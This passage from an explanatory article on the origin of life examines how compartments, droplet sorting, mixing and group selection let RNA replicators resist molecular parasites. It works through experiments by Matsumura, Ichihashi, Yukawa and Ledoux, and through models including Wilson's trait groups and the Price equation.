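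On a surface, each molecule depends on its neighbours. *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off* uses two areas around each replicator, one where it can place copies and another where its catalytic activity has an effect. Copying stops in any area that lacks an essential catalyst, as *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* describes.

This rule favours whichever essential kind is rare. Suppose kind A occupies 40% of the squares and kind B occupies 5%, arranged at random, and a molecule can be copied only if at least one of its eight neighbours is the other kind. Only 34% of A molecules have a B nearby, but 98% of B molecules have an A. B can therefore maintain its share even if A copies almost three times as fast. If each molecule could draw on 80 surrounding squares instead of eight, 98% of A molecules would have a B within reach, and the advantage of being rare would almost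 disappear. For this reason, *Spatial aspects of prebiotic replicator coexistence and community stability* (Könnyű and Czárán, 2013) examines the movement of both the replicators and the small molecules they make.

A parasite gets no such advantage from being rare. In the model in *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system* (Könnyű, Czárán and Szathmáry, 2008), a parasite needs every metabolic kind of replicator nearby, but none of them needs the parasite. A useful replicator supplies one of the required activities itself, so it needs one fewer from its neighbours. If there are two metabolic kinds, A and B, and each fills 20% of the squares, 83% of A molecules have a B among their eight neighbours, but only 68% of parasites have both an A and a B. A parasite must then copy more than 1.2 times as fast as A to gain on it.

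A faster parasite can still spread, but as it does, it displaces the molecules it needs. Copying then stops there, and as the parasites decay, replicators can move back in from nearby neighbourhoods that still have all the catalysts. Szilágyi and colleagues, several of whom developed this system, rate it among the promising models of early replicators. But its protection depends on the strict assumption that a neighbourhood missing one of the catalysts cannot get building blocks from anywhere else.

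## Can temporary compartments hold parasites back?

Protocells can purge parasites because they grow and divide, but controlled growth and division seem to require genes that have already evolved. Matsumura and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement. Replicators enter existing compartments, such as water droplets, at random and multiply there. The compartments then release their contents into a common pool, which supplies the next set of compartments. This process, called transient compartmentalization, does not require compartments to reproduce. The physicist David Lacoste (2019) suggests that changes in the environment, such as the cycle of day and night, could drive it. Temporary compartments can stop parasites from taking over if those full of parasites add less to the pool than the others do, but they only delay the takeover if every compartment adds the same amount.

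### Wilson's trait groups

Many animals and plants go through a similar cycle. In *A theory of group selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson (1975) pointed out that most organisms compete and feed within a small area and mix widely only when they disperse. A caterpillar stays on one or a few plants, but as a butterfly it crosses whole fields. Wilson called the population within each small area a trait group, because a trait such as feeding rate affects only members of the same group.

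Take two groups of 100 animals, some of which give a warning call when a predator appears. Calling is risky, so silent animals are 1.2 times as likely to survive in either group. But fewer animals die in the group with more callers:

| | Callers | Silent animals | Callers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 before predation | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Group 1 after predation | 60 | 24 | 71% |
| Group 2 before predation | 25 | 75 | 25% |
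| Group 2 after predation | 10 | 36 | 22% |
| Both groups before predation | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both groups after predation | 70 | 60 | 54% |

The callers' share falls in each group but rises in the whole population. If the groups stayed apart, silent animals would keep gaining in both until no callers remained. But if the survivors mix and form new groups, those groups start with the higher overall share of callers.

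Wilson worked out when a helpful trait spreads in this way. The trait changes its bearer's fitness by f_d and the fitness of each other member of the group by f_r. In a single group, the trait spreads only if f_d is greater than f_r. With many groups formed at random, it spreads whenever f_d is greater than zero, because bearers and non-bearers then have the same number of helpful neighbours on average and so benefit equally from their help.

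*Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* calls a trait weakly altruistic if it lowers its bearer's fitness only relative to the rest of the group, and strongly altruistic if it lowers that fitness outright. Strong altruism can spread only if altruists share groups more often than they would by chance. The warning call is strongly altruistic if it lowers the caller's own chance of survival. Random grouping would almost never make groups of 100 as different as the two in the table.

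Maynard Smith objected that a trait group is not a true unit of selection, because mixing dissolves it. According to Szilágyi and colleagues, he regarded the process as kin selection, in which help spreads because it reaches relatives that carry the same trait. Wilson partly agreed, concluding in his thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), that his process was conceptually identical to kin selection at its strongest, but that it widened the range of situations in which altruism could evolve.

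The objection identifies a drawback of pooling, though it does not change the arithmetic of the callers' share. A parasite-free protocell in the stochastic corrector model passes its good mix to its daughters, whereas a parasite-free droplet loses its mix at the end of the round, when its ribozymes go back into a pool that contains parasites. Each new round has to separate the ribozymes from the parasites again. Incomplete mixing would preserve some of the separation, and *Compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) argues that such carryover strongly affects early molecular systems.

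### The droplet experiment

Matsumura and colleagues used a ribozyme that cuts a particular RNA. They inserted it into a short RNA that Qβ replicase copies readily, and they supplied the replicase themselves, so the ribozyme played no part in copying. The target RNA gave off orange light when the ribozyme cut it, and a green dye showed the total amount of RNA in each droplet. A droplet that glowed green but not orange contained only inactive RNA, mostly mutants that had lost the ribozyme and become shorter.

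Each round began with 290 femtograms of RNA in 50 microlitres of fresh solution. In the first round this was about 1.5 million ribozyme molecules, or 0.4 per droplet on average. The droplets were 28 micrometres across and held 12 picolitres each. After three hours of copying, the researchers collected the RNA and used a sample to start the next round. They ran each of three treatments twice:

| Treatment | RNA used for the next round | Result |
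|---|---|---|
| One undivided volume | All of it | Ribozyme gone by round 4 |
| About a million droplets, unsorted | RNA from all droplets | Ribozyme essentially gone by round 7 |
| About a million droplets, sorted | RNA from droplets that glowed orange above a set brightness | Ribozyme still present at round 9, the last |

Without sorting, more than 87% of the droplets with copied RNA showed ribozyme activity in round 1, but fewer than 0.05% did by round 9. With sorting, more than 86% still did in round 9, although many kinds of shorter parasite were present.

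Droplets slow the spread of parasites even without sorting, because they limit the advantage of copying faster. Each droplet contained about 2.6 million replicase molecules. RNA multiplies exponentially until there is roughly one RNA for each replicase, and after that the proportions of ribozyme and parasite stay fixed. A single ribozyme, which doubles every 25 seconds, reaches that point in about nine minutes, while a parasite that copies 1.46 times as fast reaches it in about six. Both have three hours to replicate, so a parasite alone in a droplet produces about as much RNA as a ribozyme alone in another. The parasite increases relative to the ribozyme only when they share a droplet. Nothing offset that increase in the unsorted treatment, so the parasites still outcompeted the ribozymes.

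Matsumura and colleagues also tested whether sorting could remove parasites that were already common. They mixed one part ribozyme with four parts of the parasite that copies 1.46 times as fast, and started with about 0.6 molecules per droplet. The ribozyme's share of the RNA rose from 0.19 to 0.92 by round 3 and then levelled off. The share of RNA-filled droplets with ribozyme activity rose from at most 10.3% to at least 90.6%.

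### The number of founders

Sorting works best when few molecules enter each droplet. If they enter at random and their average number is λ, the founding number, the chance that a droplet receives exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ)/k!

With four parasites for every ribozyme, the average number of parasites per droplet is 0.8λ. The chance that a ribozyme lands in a droplet with no parasite is therefore e^(−0.8λ). At λ = 0.6 this is about 62%, so most ribozymes multiply without parasites. At λ = 7 it is 0.4%, which leaves almost no parasite-free droplets to select by sorting. But a low founding number wastes space, since 55% of droplets are empty at λ = 0.6.

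The last round of one sorted experiment showed this effect directly. In round 8, with λ at 4.4, the ribozyme made up 78% of the RNA. Matsumura and colleagues then ran round 9 at two founding numbers. The ribozyme's share fell to 28% at λ = 6.9 but rose to 83% at λ = 0.60. If 22% of the founders were parasites, as the round 8 figure suggests, a ribozyme had a 22% chance of being in a compartment without parasites at λ = 6.9 and an 88% chance at λ = 0.60.

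Nine rounds are too few to show that the ribozyme would persist indefinitely. Better evidence that sorting stops the takeover is that the ribozyme's share stayed high when it was common at the start, and returned to a high level when parasites outnumbered it four to one.

### A model of the cycle

Blokhuis, Lacoste and colleagues (2018), in *Selection Dynamics in Transient Compartmentalization*, reduced the experiment to two parameters, λ and Λ. The second, Λ, is the ratio of how much a parasite multiplies to how much a ribozyme multiplies before copying in the droplet slows down. If one parasite leaves 100 descendants and one ribozyme leaves 10, Λ is 10.

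Suppose a droplet starts with n molecules, of which m are ribozymes. When copying ends, the ribozymes' share of the droplet is

x̄ = m / (m + (n − m)Λ)

The model then sorts the droplets. A droplet passes with probability

f(x̄) = ½[1 + tanh((x̄ − 0.25)/0.1)]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so f rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A droplet has an even chance of passing if a quarter of its RNA is ribozyme. About one in 149 droplets with only parasites passes by mistake.

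Let x be the ribozymes' share of the pool at the start of a round. Each founder is a ribozyme with probability x, so the Poisson and binomial distributions together give the probability P(n, m) of every possible starting mix. The ribozymes' share at the start of the next round is

x′ = Σ x̄ f(x̄) P(n, m) / Σ f(x̄) P(n, m)

The sums run over all starting mixes. Every occupied droplet produces the same total amount of RNA, so the numerator adds up the ribozymes that pass and the denominator adds up all the RNA that passes. Repeating the calculation shows where the ribozymes' share settles. This version leaves out mutation and random variation in growth.

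### Mild and harmful parasites

Matsumura and colleagues found that sorting changed which parasites did well. In their own model, new parasites kept arising by mutation. In a single undivided volume or in unsorted droplets, the fastest parasite took over, copying 1.60 times as fast as the ribozyme. In sorted droplets, the most common parasite copied only 1.18 times as fast. In their experiment, too, mild parasites were more frequent with sorting than in the undivided volume.

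A droplet that starts with four ribozymes and one parasite shows why. In the supplement to their paper, Blokhuis and colleagues convert copying speed into Λ by assuming that a single molecule doubles about 21.4 times before copying slows. Their conversion and sorting rule give the following results:

| Parasite's copying speed relative to the ribozyme | Λ | Ribozymes' share at the end | Chance that the droplet passes | Expected parasite output, as a share of a full droplet |
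|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 80% | nearly 100% | 20% |
| 1.18 | 9.6 | 29% | 71% | 50% |
| 1.21 | 13 | 24% | 43% | 33% |
| 1.46 | 107 | 4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 1.60 | 260 | 2% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If five founders were equally successful, each would supply 20% of a full droplet. The parasite with a speed of 1.18 does much better than that, because it fills most of the droplet but usually leaves enough ribozyme for the droplet to pass selection. The parasite with a speed of 1.46 fills almost the whole droplet, so the droplet fails and the parasite is lost with it. Selection therefore removes very harmful parasites, while mild ones persist.

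Sorting also makes the parasites dependent on the ribozyme. In the undivided volume, the short mutants competed with the ribozyme for the supplied replicase and were copied faster, but they could have multiplied just as well without the ribozyme. With sorting, they reached the next round only if their droplet also contained a ribozyme. Matsumura and colleagues suggest that this mild, varied set of parasites could later have supplied new functions, much as spare gene copies do in present-day organisms, but the experiment did not test this.

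### Four possible outcomes

Depending on λ and Λ, the model of Blokhuis and colleagues has four regions:

| Long-run outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Only ribozymes remain | λ below 6.95 and very harmful parasites |
| Ribozymes and parasites coexist | λ = 5 and Λ = 10 |
| Whichever is common at first wins | λ between 6.95 and 149 and very harmful parasites |
| Only parasites remain | λ = 10 and Λ = 5 |

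The limits of 6.95 and 149 apply when a single parasite is enough to take over a droplet, and a short argument explains both.

A rare parasite in a pool of ribozymes takes over any droplet it enters, while an average founder has to share its droplet. The mean number of founders in an occupied droplet is λ/(1 − e^(−λ)), so without sorting, the parasite's share of the pool grows by this factor in each round. The factor is only 1.2 at λ = 0.4, but it is seven at λ = 7. In an undivided volume, the parasite's share would grow roughly Λ-fold as long as it remained rare. Droplets therefore delay the parasite's spread even without sorting, but the delay is shorter in practice because new parasites keep arising.

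Sorting lets through only 1 in 149 droplets taken over by parasites. The factor becomes λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) divided by 149, so a rare parasite can spread only if λ exceeds about 149.

Now take a rare ribozyme in a pool of parasites. It leaves descendants only if it has a droplet to itself, but that droplet is then 149 times as likely to pass as the others. Its share grows by a factor of

149λ/(e^λ − 1)

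At λ = 0.6 the factor is about 109, which is why sorting could remove parasites so quickly. It falls to about five at λ = 5 and drops below one at λ = 6.95. Above that value, an established population of ribozymes can still keep out very harmful parasites, but the ribozymes cannot recover once parasites have taken over.

Different limits apply to milder parasites because they can share a droplet without ruining it. With 10 founders per droplet (λ = 10) and parasites that left five times as many descendants as ribozymes in each round (Λ = 5), the parasites displaced the ribozymes even though ribozymes made up 99.9% of the pool at the start. A droplet with nine ribozymes and one such parasite ends with 64% ribozyme and almost always passes, so sorting does little to stop the parasite until it is common. By then, almost no droplet starts with enough ribozymes to pass. When λ is large, ribozymes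 can persist only if Λ is below about 1 + 19.9/λ, which is about 1.2 for 100 founders per droplet.

The form of the sorting rule matters less. Blokhuis and colleagues replaced the sharp step with a straight line, so a droplet's chance of passing rose steadily with its ribozyme content. The limits for very harmful parasites stayed the same, since they depend only on how much more often a droplet full of ribozymes passes than one full of parasites. The boundaries for milder parasites moved, but the general pattern was similar.

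### Selection without an experimenter

One objection to the 2016 experiment is that the researchers did the selecting. The ribozyme cut a target they had added, which made its droplet glow, and a machine kept the glowing droplets. Cutting the target did not help the droplet copy RNA. When the researchers left out the sorting step, the ribozyme disappeared.

*Early RNA may have used isolation strategy to defeat useless mutants*, a Science News report on the experiment, notes that a cell whose RNA could not catalyse reactions would probably die, and that the sorting imitated this selection. Matsumura and colleagues argue that selection could work in nature without destroying the bad compartments, as long as compartments with more useful replicators put more RNA into the pool. For example, a droplet with more copies of a ribozyme that replicates both itself and parasites would produce more RNA.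 They suggest that natural compartments could have been droplets in the air, small cavities in hydrothermal vents, pockets of liquid in ice, clusters on mineral surfaces or lipid vesicles.

The model indicates how large the difference in output would have to be. Suppose that a droplet of ribozymes puts s times as much RNA into the pool as a droplet of parasites. Replacing 149 with s in the two factors gives these limits for very harmful parasites:

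| Advantage of ribozyme droplets (s) | A rare ribozyme spreads if λ is below | Ribozymes keep out a rare parasite if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsorted) | never | never |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 149 (the modelled sorting) | 7.0 | 149 |

Even a twofold advantage is enough if most occupied droplets start with only one or two molecules. Natural selection among droplets could therefore have worked even if it was much weaker than the laboratory sorting. That answers part of the objection, but something must still produce the advantage, and the listed compartments do not do so merely by keeping molecules apart. *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles* similarly distinguishes between slowing parasites, which compartments do, and purging them, which long-term survival requires.

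A ribozyme that copies RNA would provide the advantage, because parasites could not multiply without it. Szilágyi and colleagues describe a similar trait-group model, based on defective viruses that can multiply only with the help of complete ones. Groups with only defective viruses die out, so the complete viruses never disappear. If the complete viruses help themselves more than they help the defective ones, the defective ones disappear. Otherwise the two coexist.

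However, very low founding numbers are less useful with such a ribozyme. In the experiment, a single ribozyme could fill a droplet because the researchers had supplied millions of replicase molecules. An RNA replicase needs a second one to copy it, so at least two have to enter the same droplet. Suppose half the molecules in the pool are replicases and half are parasites. At λ = 0.6, only 2.7% of droplets receive two or more replicases and no parasite, mainly because few receive two replicases. The figure rises to 10% at λ = 2.5, then falls to 2.6% at λ = 7, where nearly all droplets receive a parasite.

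Nobody had a suitable ribozyme in 2016. Koonin reports that researchers have since evolved one of only 45 bases that copies RNA. It can synthesise both itself and its complementary strand, according to the 2026 paper he cites. Such a molecule could let researchers test transient compartmentalization without sorting or a supplied replicase. Droplet experiments in which the host RNA encodes its own protein replicase already avoid sorting by ribozyme activity, although researchers still supply the machinery that makes the protein.

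## What happens when compartmentalized RNA evolves for hundreds of generations?

Norikazu Ichihashi, Tetsuya Yomo and their colleagues in Japan avoid sorting by using an RNA that encodes its own replicase. They introduced the system in 2013 and have since let it evolve in droplets for thousands of hours, while copying errors kept producing parasites. Host and parasite both vanished within days in an undivided volume, but in droplets the hosts lasted for 240 rounds of copying and dilution, and five lineages ended up coexisting. But this protection depended on how the droplets mixed. RNA from the same experiments lost its diversity and often went extinct in a reactor that stirred the droplets continuously.

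### A host that encodes its replicase

The host RNA is about 2,000 bases long and carries the gene for the part of Qβ replicase that does the copying. The researchers add the purified components that bacteria use to make proteins. Two of these components also join the encoded part to complete the replicase, which then copies the host RNA.

The replicase also copies parasites, which are shorter RNAs that have lost the gene but kept the end sequences the replicase recognises. They are usually about 220 bases long and multiply much faster than the host. They probably arise when RNA strands recombine and lose the middle of the sequence. Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016) support this explanation in *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system* by pointing out that parasites appear only when host RNA is present.

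The host RNA is far shorter than its error threshold allows. Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues, in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020), report that the replicase makes about one error per 100,000 bases. For an RNA with a tenfold copying advantage, Eigen's formula then gives a maximum length of about 230,000 bases. The experiments therefore test the parasite problem separately from copying errors.

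Matsumura's group put replicase in every droplet, but in the system of Ichihashi and Yomo, a droplet makes replicase only if it contains a host RNA. Parasites in a droplet without a host cannot multiply, so when the droplets next mix, that droplet returns only the RNAs it received. A droplet in which a host has multiplied returns many more, so selection between droplets results from the chemistry itself. A single host RNA can start copying, unlike a single RNA replicase, because the host encodes a separate protein that can copy it.

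### Oscillation in droplets

Bansho and colleagues compared an undivided volume with water droplets in oil, each about two micrometres across. Both treatments began with 1 nanomolar (nM) host RNA. In each round, they let copying run for five hours at 37°C, then diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh solution.

Parasites appeared within 5 to 10 hours in both the droplets and the undivided volume, and became about 100 times as common as the host. Both RNAs then declined. In the undivided volume, they became undetectable and remained so through five more rounds. In the droplets, both rose again between 45 and 70 hours, then fell. The researchers extended the droplet treatment from 19 rounds (95 hours) to 43 rounds (215 hours), and the oscillation continued throughout.

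Droplets help a scarce host partly by keeping its replicase close. One molecule in a droplet of this size is a concentration of about 0.4 nM, which Bansho and colleagues consider high enough for copying. In an undivided volume with 0.001 nM of host, the replicase would be so dilute that it would rarely meet any RNA.

A scarce host can also land in a droplet without parasites. At 0.1 nM, there is an average of 0.25 parasites per droplet, so the Poisson distribution gives a host a chance of e^(−0.25), or 78%, of having none. Bansho and colleagues calculated this figure for a point in the cycle with 0.001 nM of host and 0.1 nM of parasite. The same calculation at other concentrations shows why the populations oscillate:

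| Parasite concentration | Average parasites per droplet | Chance that a host has a parasite-free droplet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nM | 0.025 | 98% |
| 0.1 nM | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1 nM | 2.5 | 8% |
| 10 nM | 25 | about 1 in 70 billion |

When parasites reach 10 nM, nearly every host shares its droplet with them, and they occupy the replicase. Copying slows, and dilution reduces both RNAs. Three fivefold dilutions without copying would bring the parasites below 0.1 nM, where most hosts are again in droplets without parasites. The hosts multiply there until mixing brings them back into contact with parasites, and the cycle repeats. This calculation assumes complete mixing between rounds.

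Population size also matters. At its first two low points, the host's concentration fell to about 0.001 nM, or one molecule for every 400 droplets. Furubayashi and colleagues put the number of droplets in each round at about two billion, so about five million hosts remained. In an experiment with only 2,000 droplets, the same concentration would have left about five hosts, and chance could easily have eliminated them.

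### Resistance to the parasite

The oscillation changed as the host evolved. At the third low point, the host's concentration was about 100 times as high as at the first two, and at the fourth about 1,000 times as high. The host's measured concentration was higher than the parasite's at 105, 150 and 200 hours. The parasite measurements are less certain, because a gel showed a band of parasite RNA at 105 hours although the main method had found little.

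Bansho and colleagues tested whether the host had become resistant by mixing 10 nM of host RNA with a 100-fold excess of parasite. The parasite multiplied while the original host barely did, but a host isolated after 215 hours multiplied to almost the same amount as the parasite.

A second test showed that most of this resistance came from the replicase. The researchers purified the original and evolved versions of the enzyme and gave each equal amounts of host and parasite RNA, while preventing the host RNA from producing more replicase. The original replicase copied mainly the parasite, whichever host was present. The evolved replicase copied both the original and the evolved host, but no detectable parasite. It differed from the original at four amino acids.

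Maynard Smith's objection to the hypercycle would apply to this improvement in an undivided volume, because the evolved replicase would copy every host equally well. In a droplet, the replicase stays for five hours with the RNA that encodes it and mostly copies that RNA. Droplets therefore let selection favour hosts whose replicases discriminate against parasites, in addition to giving hosts a temporary refuge.

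### From 43 rounds to 240

Resistance did not eliminate the parasites. When Furubayashi and colleagues continued the run to 120 rounds (600 hours), new parasites of about 1,000 and 500 bases appeared. These had kept more of the host's sequence than the earlier ones, including part of an internal site that the replicase binds. The researchers describe this as an arms race, in which hosts and parasites adapt to each other in turn. The original type of parasite also persisted as a separate lineage. It carried 18 mutations that no host shared, so many of its later forms must have descended from earlier parasites.

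Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, extended the run to 240 rounds (1,200 hours). Until about round 190, each main host lineage's share of the host population swung between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. Over the last 50 or so rounds, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted, and each host lineage stayed above 3% of the host population.

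The host HL2 made a replicase that copied all five lineages. Another host, HL1, could use both its own replicase and HL2's, while HL3 relied largely on HL2's. One parasite depended entirely on HL2, and the other could use the replicase of any host. HL2 helps the other lineages, but the two parasites encode no replicase and still use the hosts' replicases, so Quanta Magazine (2022) overstates the change when it describes the lineages as having stopped competing and begun to cooperate.

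This is strong evidence that, under these conditions, the droplets stopped a parasite takeover rather than only delaying it. Without copying, 14 fivefold dilutions would reduce six billion RNA molecules to one, so no RNA could have lasted 240 rounds without replicating. The parasites' share also did not rise steadily from one round to the next.

In two further runs, several host and parasite lineages again coexisted, although the lineages accumulated different mutations. Both runs began with droplets from round 76 of the main run, so they do not show how often a fresh population would get through the first 76 rounds.

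The coexistence of all five lineages was harder to reproduce with selected RNAs. When Mizuuchi and colleagues started a new series with one RNA from each lineage, HL3 soon disappeared, while the other four persisted for at least 22 rounds. A single RNA may not represent the variety that sustained its lineage in the original population.

### Extinction in a stirred reactor

In *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* (2026), Kohtoh Yukawa and colleagues in Ichihashi's group got the opposite result. They put part of the RNA population from the manual experiments in a droplet flow reactor, which automatically circulates, stirs and dilutes the droplets. Over 5,000 hours, the population became less diverse, and in the later stages it often went extinct. In a conference abstract, the researchers use the term "extinction-like dynamics", so some of these events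 may have been collapses to very low concentrations.

The droplets in the reactor were still compartments, but the researchers had changed how those compartments exchanged their contents. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* describes the difference in mixing:

| | Manual transfers | Flow reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Fivefold, every five hours | More frequent |
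| Stirring | Vigorous, once per round after copying | Gentle and continuous |
| Longest run | 1,200 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Diversity | Rose to five coexisting lineages | Declined |
| Extinction | None in 240 rounds | Frequent in the later stages |

It is safest to compare the two experiments in hours, because Yukawa's group reports 1,600 generations for the reactor, whereas the manual experiments count rounds. A population must double about 2.3 times to recover from a fivefold dilution, so 240 rounds correspond to roughly 560 doublings, although AZoLifeSciences treats them as 240 generations. In hours, the reactor run was a little over four times as long.

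Because the experiments differed in length, it is unclear whether the manual population would also have died out if the researchers had continued it to 5,000 hours. The loss of diversity is easier to attribute to the reactor because the researchers traced it to the reactor's conditions in separate tests.

An earlier reactor experiment shows that stronger mixing does not always cause a quick collapse. *Automated in vitro evolution of a translation-coupled RNA replication system* (2018) describes two 400-hour runs. A faster-replicating host took over in the run with little mixing, and a parasite-resistant host took over in the run with more. This is what one would expect if mixing brings hosts into contact with parasites more often, but one run at each mixing level is weak evidence. The later experiment lasted more than twelve times as long and started with RNA that had already evolved alongside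 parasites, yet it still ended in repeated extinctions.

### The causes of decline

Yukawa's group grew selected RNAs together to test why diversity was lost, and concluded that the main cause was the shorter time for copying between dilutions. Shorter intervals can eliminate a slower lineage even if it never competes with a faster one. Suppose that one host multiplies 30-fold in five hours and another tenfold. Both can withstand a fivefold dilution every five hours. If the same dilution comes every two and a half hours, the faster host multiplies 5.5-fold between dilutions and persists, but the slower one multiplies only 3.2-fold and falls to about a ten-thousandth of its starting number in 20 dilutions.

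The reactor combined frequent dilution with frequent stirring, which is a separate problem. Yukawa, Yoshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied frequent stirring with serial dilutions and simulations in *The influence of environmental conditions on diversity and extinction*. They found that frequent agitation mixes hosts and parasites too thoroughly and disrupts frequency-dependent coexistence, in which a replicator does better when it is rare.

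One possible reason, based on the calculation for the manual experiment, is that repeated mixing exposes hosts to parasites more often. With an average of 0.25 parasites per droplet, a host has a 78% chance of being in a droplet without parasites after one complete mixing. If the contents mix completely five times during the five hours of copying, and the average stays the same, the chance of avoiding parasites every time is only 29%. With 20 mixings, it is less than 1%. Stirring can also separate a host from the replicase it has produced, so more of the copying benefits other RNAs instead of that host.

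The evidence on the extinctions is less direct. From the RNAs that emerged during the run, Yukawa's group inferred that highly competitive parasites had appeared and that hosts with a reduced ability to replicate had become dominant. The researchers suggest that these poorer replicators took over through genetic drift, the random change in a population's composition that can let slightly harmful mutations spread when few individuals reproduce. According to AZoLifeSciences, the proposed sequence is that mixing lowers the host's concentration, drift lets harmful mutations accumulate, and these mutations lower the concentration further until the host dies out.

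Drift is a possible explanation, but the researchers have not established it. As a rule of thumb, drift outweighs selection against a mutation only when the mutation reduces fitness by less than about one divided by the number of individuals that reproduce. The manual run had five million hosts at its low point, and in a population of that size a mutation that reduced replication by even 0.1% would be far too harmful to spread by drift alone. Drift therefore works as an explanation only if the reactor's population fell much lower or a small fraction of the hosts left most of the descendants. Selection could also favour a host that copies itself poorly in isolation if it does well among other RNAs, as HL3 did when it used HL2's replicase.

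### What droplets carry over between rounds

Too much mixing between droplets is harmful, but some is better than none, as Barnabé Ledoux, Ryo Mizuuchi, David Lacoste and their colleagues found in *Compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (PNAS, April 2026). Most models of transient compartmentalization assume complete pooling after each round. The researchers instead modelled partial pooling, in which each droplet keeps some of its contents, and they call this carryover compositional memory.

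Partial pooling preserves part of the difference between droplets. If stirring replaces half of a droplet's contents with an average sample from the others, a droplet with 40 percentage points more host than average still has 20 points more. A second stirring reduces the difference to 10 points and a third to 5. Partial pooling therefore lets a droplet with few parasites keep some of its advantage for several rounds, but it also keeps hosts together with the parasites in heavily infected droplets.

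The researchers then varied the mixing in experiments with host and parasite RNAs, using fluorescent molecules to measure how much material the droplets exchanged. According to Waseda University's *分子の「混ざり方」と「過去の状態」が振る舞いを左右* (2026), a press release on the work, parasites tended to dominate when mixing was weak. With sufficient mixing, hosts and parasites were more often in different droplets, and the hosts were more likely to persist. Stronger dilution also helped the hosts.

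The manual procedure suggests why some mixing is necessary. Just after a fivefold dilution, one droplet in five is old and contains RNA, and the rest contain only fresh solution. Unless the droplets fuse and divide, the hosts stay in the old droplets with any parasites, where supplies are being used up. Mixing moves hosts into fresh droplets and gives them a new chance to separate from parasites.

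Mixing can separate hosts from parasites or bring them together, depending on how many molecules enter each droplet. As in Matsumura's experiment, many hosts escape parasites only when that number is low. This may be why dilution helped hosts in Ledoux's experiments, although very frequent dilution in Yukawa's reactor left too little time for copying.

The timing of the mixing probably matters too. In the manual experiments, hosts could multiply undisturbed for five hours before the droplets mixed, whereas the reactor kept exchanging the droplets' contents during copying. Ledoux and colleagues' finding that sufficient mixing helps is therefore compatible with Yukawa and colleagues' finding that frequent agitation does harm.

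Ledoux and colleagues also compared their model with an experiment in which four kinds of RNA coexisted while their shares rose and fell periodically. The model reproduced this pattern when mixing was intermediate. But it only describes how existing RNAs change in number, and Waseda University lists the effect of mixing on long-term evolution as a question for future work. Yukawa's reactor run is the most direct evidence on that question, but it changed dilution and stirring together, so it cannot show how much mixing an evolving population would tolerate if it had enough time to copy.

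## How much leakage, mixing and mutation can grouping tolerate?

Grouping protects cooperators only while the groups differ in how many cooperators they contain. Leakage and mixing make groups more alike, and mutation adds parasites to groups that had none. The size and number of the groups largely determine how much of this the cooperators can withstand. A little leakage can help if cooperators need one another's products. But when mutation keeps producing parasites, cooperators can usually do no better than coexist with them.

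### The Price equation

The callers in Wilson's example lost ground in both groups but gained in the population as a whole. An equation named after the geneticist George Price separates the two effects:

Δp = Cov(wⱼ, pⱼ)/w̄ + E(wⱼΔpⱼ)/w̄

- p is the cooperators' share of the whole population, and Δp is its change over one round.
- pⱼ is the cooperators' share of group j, and Δpⱼ is its change over the same round.
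- wⱼ is the average number of descendants per member of group j, and w̄ is the average for the whole population.
- E is the average over all groups, weighted by their size.
- Cov is the covariance, the weighted average of (wⱼ − w̄)(pⱼ − p).

The between-group term, Cov(wⱼ, pⱼ)/w̄, is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster, which *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* assumes when it uses the equation. The within-group term, E(wⱼΔpⱼ)/w̄, is negative when parasites increase relative to cooperators within groups.

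Suppose that cooperators do all the copying in their group, so that each cooperator leaves 10pⱼ copies and each parasite leaves 15pⱼ:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and parasites before copying | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | 100 and 100 |
| Cooperators and parasites after copying | 640 and 240 | 40 and 240 | 680 and 480 |
| Cooperators' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
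| Cooperators' share after | 73% | 14% | 59% |

The average member leaves 8.8 descendants in group 1, 2.8 in group 2 and 5.8 overall. The covariance is therefore 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the between-group term is 0.9/5.8, a gain of 15.5 percentage points. The within-group term is a loss of 6.9 points, so the overall gain is 8.6 points.

If the groups never mix, this gain is temporary. The cooperators' overall share reaches 60% after two rounds, then falls to 54% after three, 44% after four and 6% after ten. By the third round, group 1 makes up more than 98% of the population, so almost no difference between groups remains, while parasites keep gaining inside group 1.

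Pooling the molecules and forming new groups can restore the differences between groups, but only if the new groups are small. When each group receives N founders at random from a pool where the cooperators' share is p, the variance in that share among groups is p(1 − p)/N. The two groups in the example have a variance of 0.09. Groups formed from an even mixture would need about three founders each to match it.

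*Natural selection in compartmentalized environment with reshuffling* (Zadorin and Rondelez, 2017) extends Price's formula to droplets that receive new molecules at random in every round. In the simplest case, a droplet's output is proportional to the total activity of its molecules, which share the output equally. A more active molecule then keeps, on average, only a fraction (1 − e^(−λ))/λ of the advantage it would have alone, where λ is the founding number. This fraction is 63% at λ = 1, 10% at λ = 10 and 1% at λ = 100.

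The most active molecule still wins at any founding number, but more slowly when that number is high. This result assumes equal sharing and no mutation. A parasite that copies faster than the other molecules in its droplet keeps that advantage at high founding numbers, while selection between droplets weakens.

### Migration between groups that split

Groups can also stay different by splitting, as protocells do. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, modelled m groups of at most n individuals each. A cooperator pays a cost c to give another member of its group a benefit b. Offspring stay in their parent's group, and a group that reaches the maximum size can split in two, in which case another group dies. Selection favours cooperators if

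b/c > 1 + n/m

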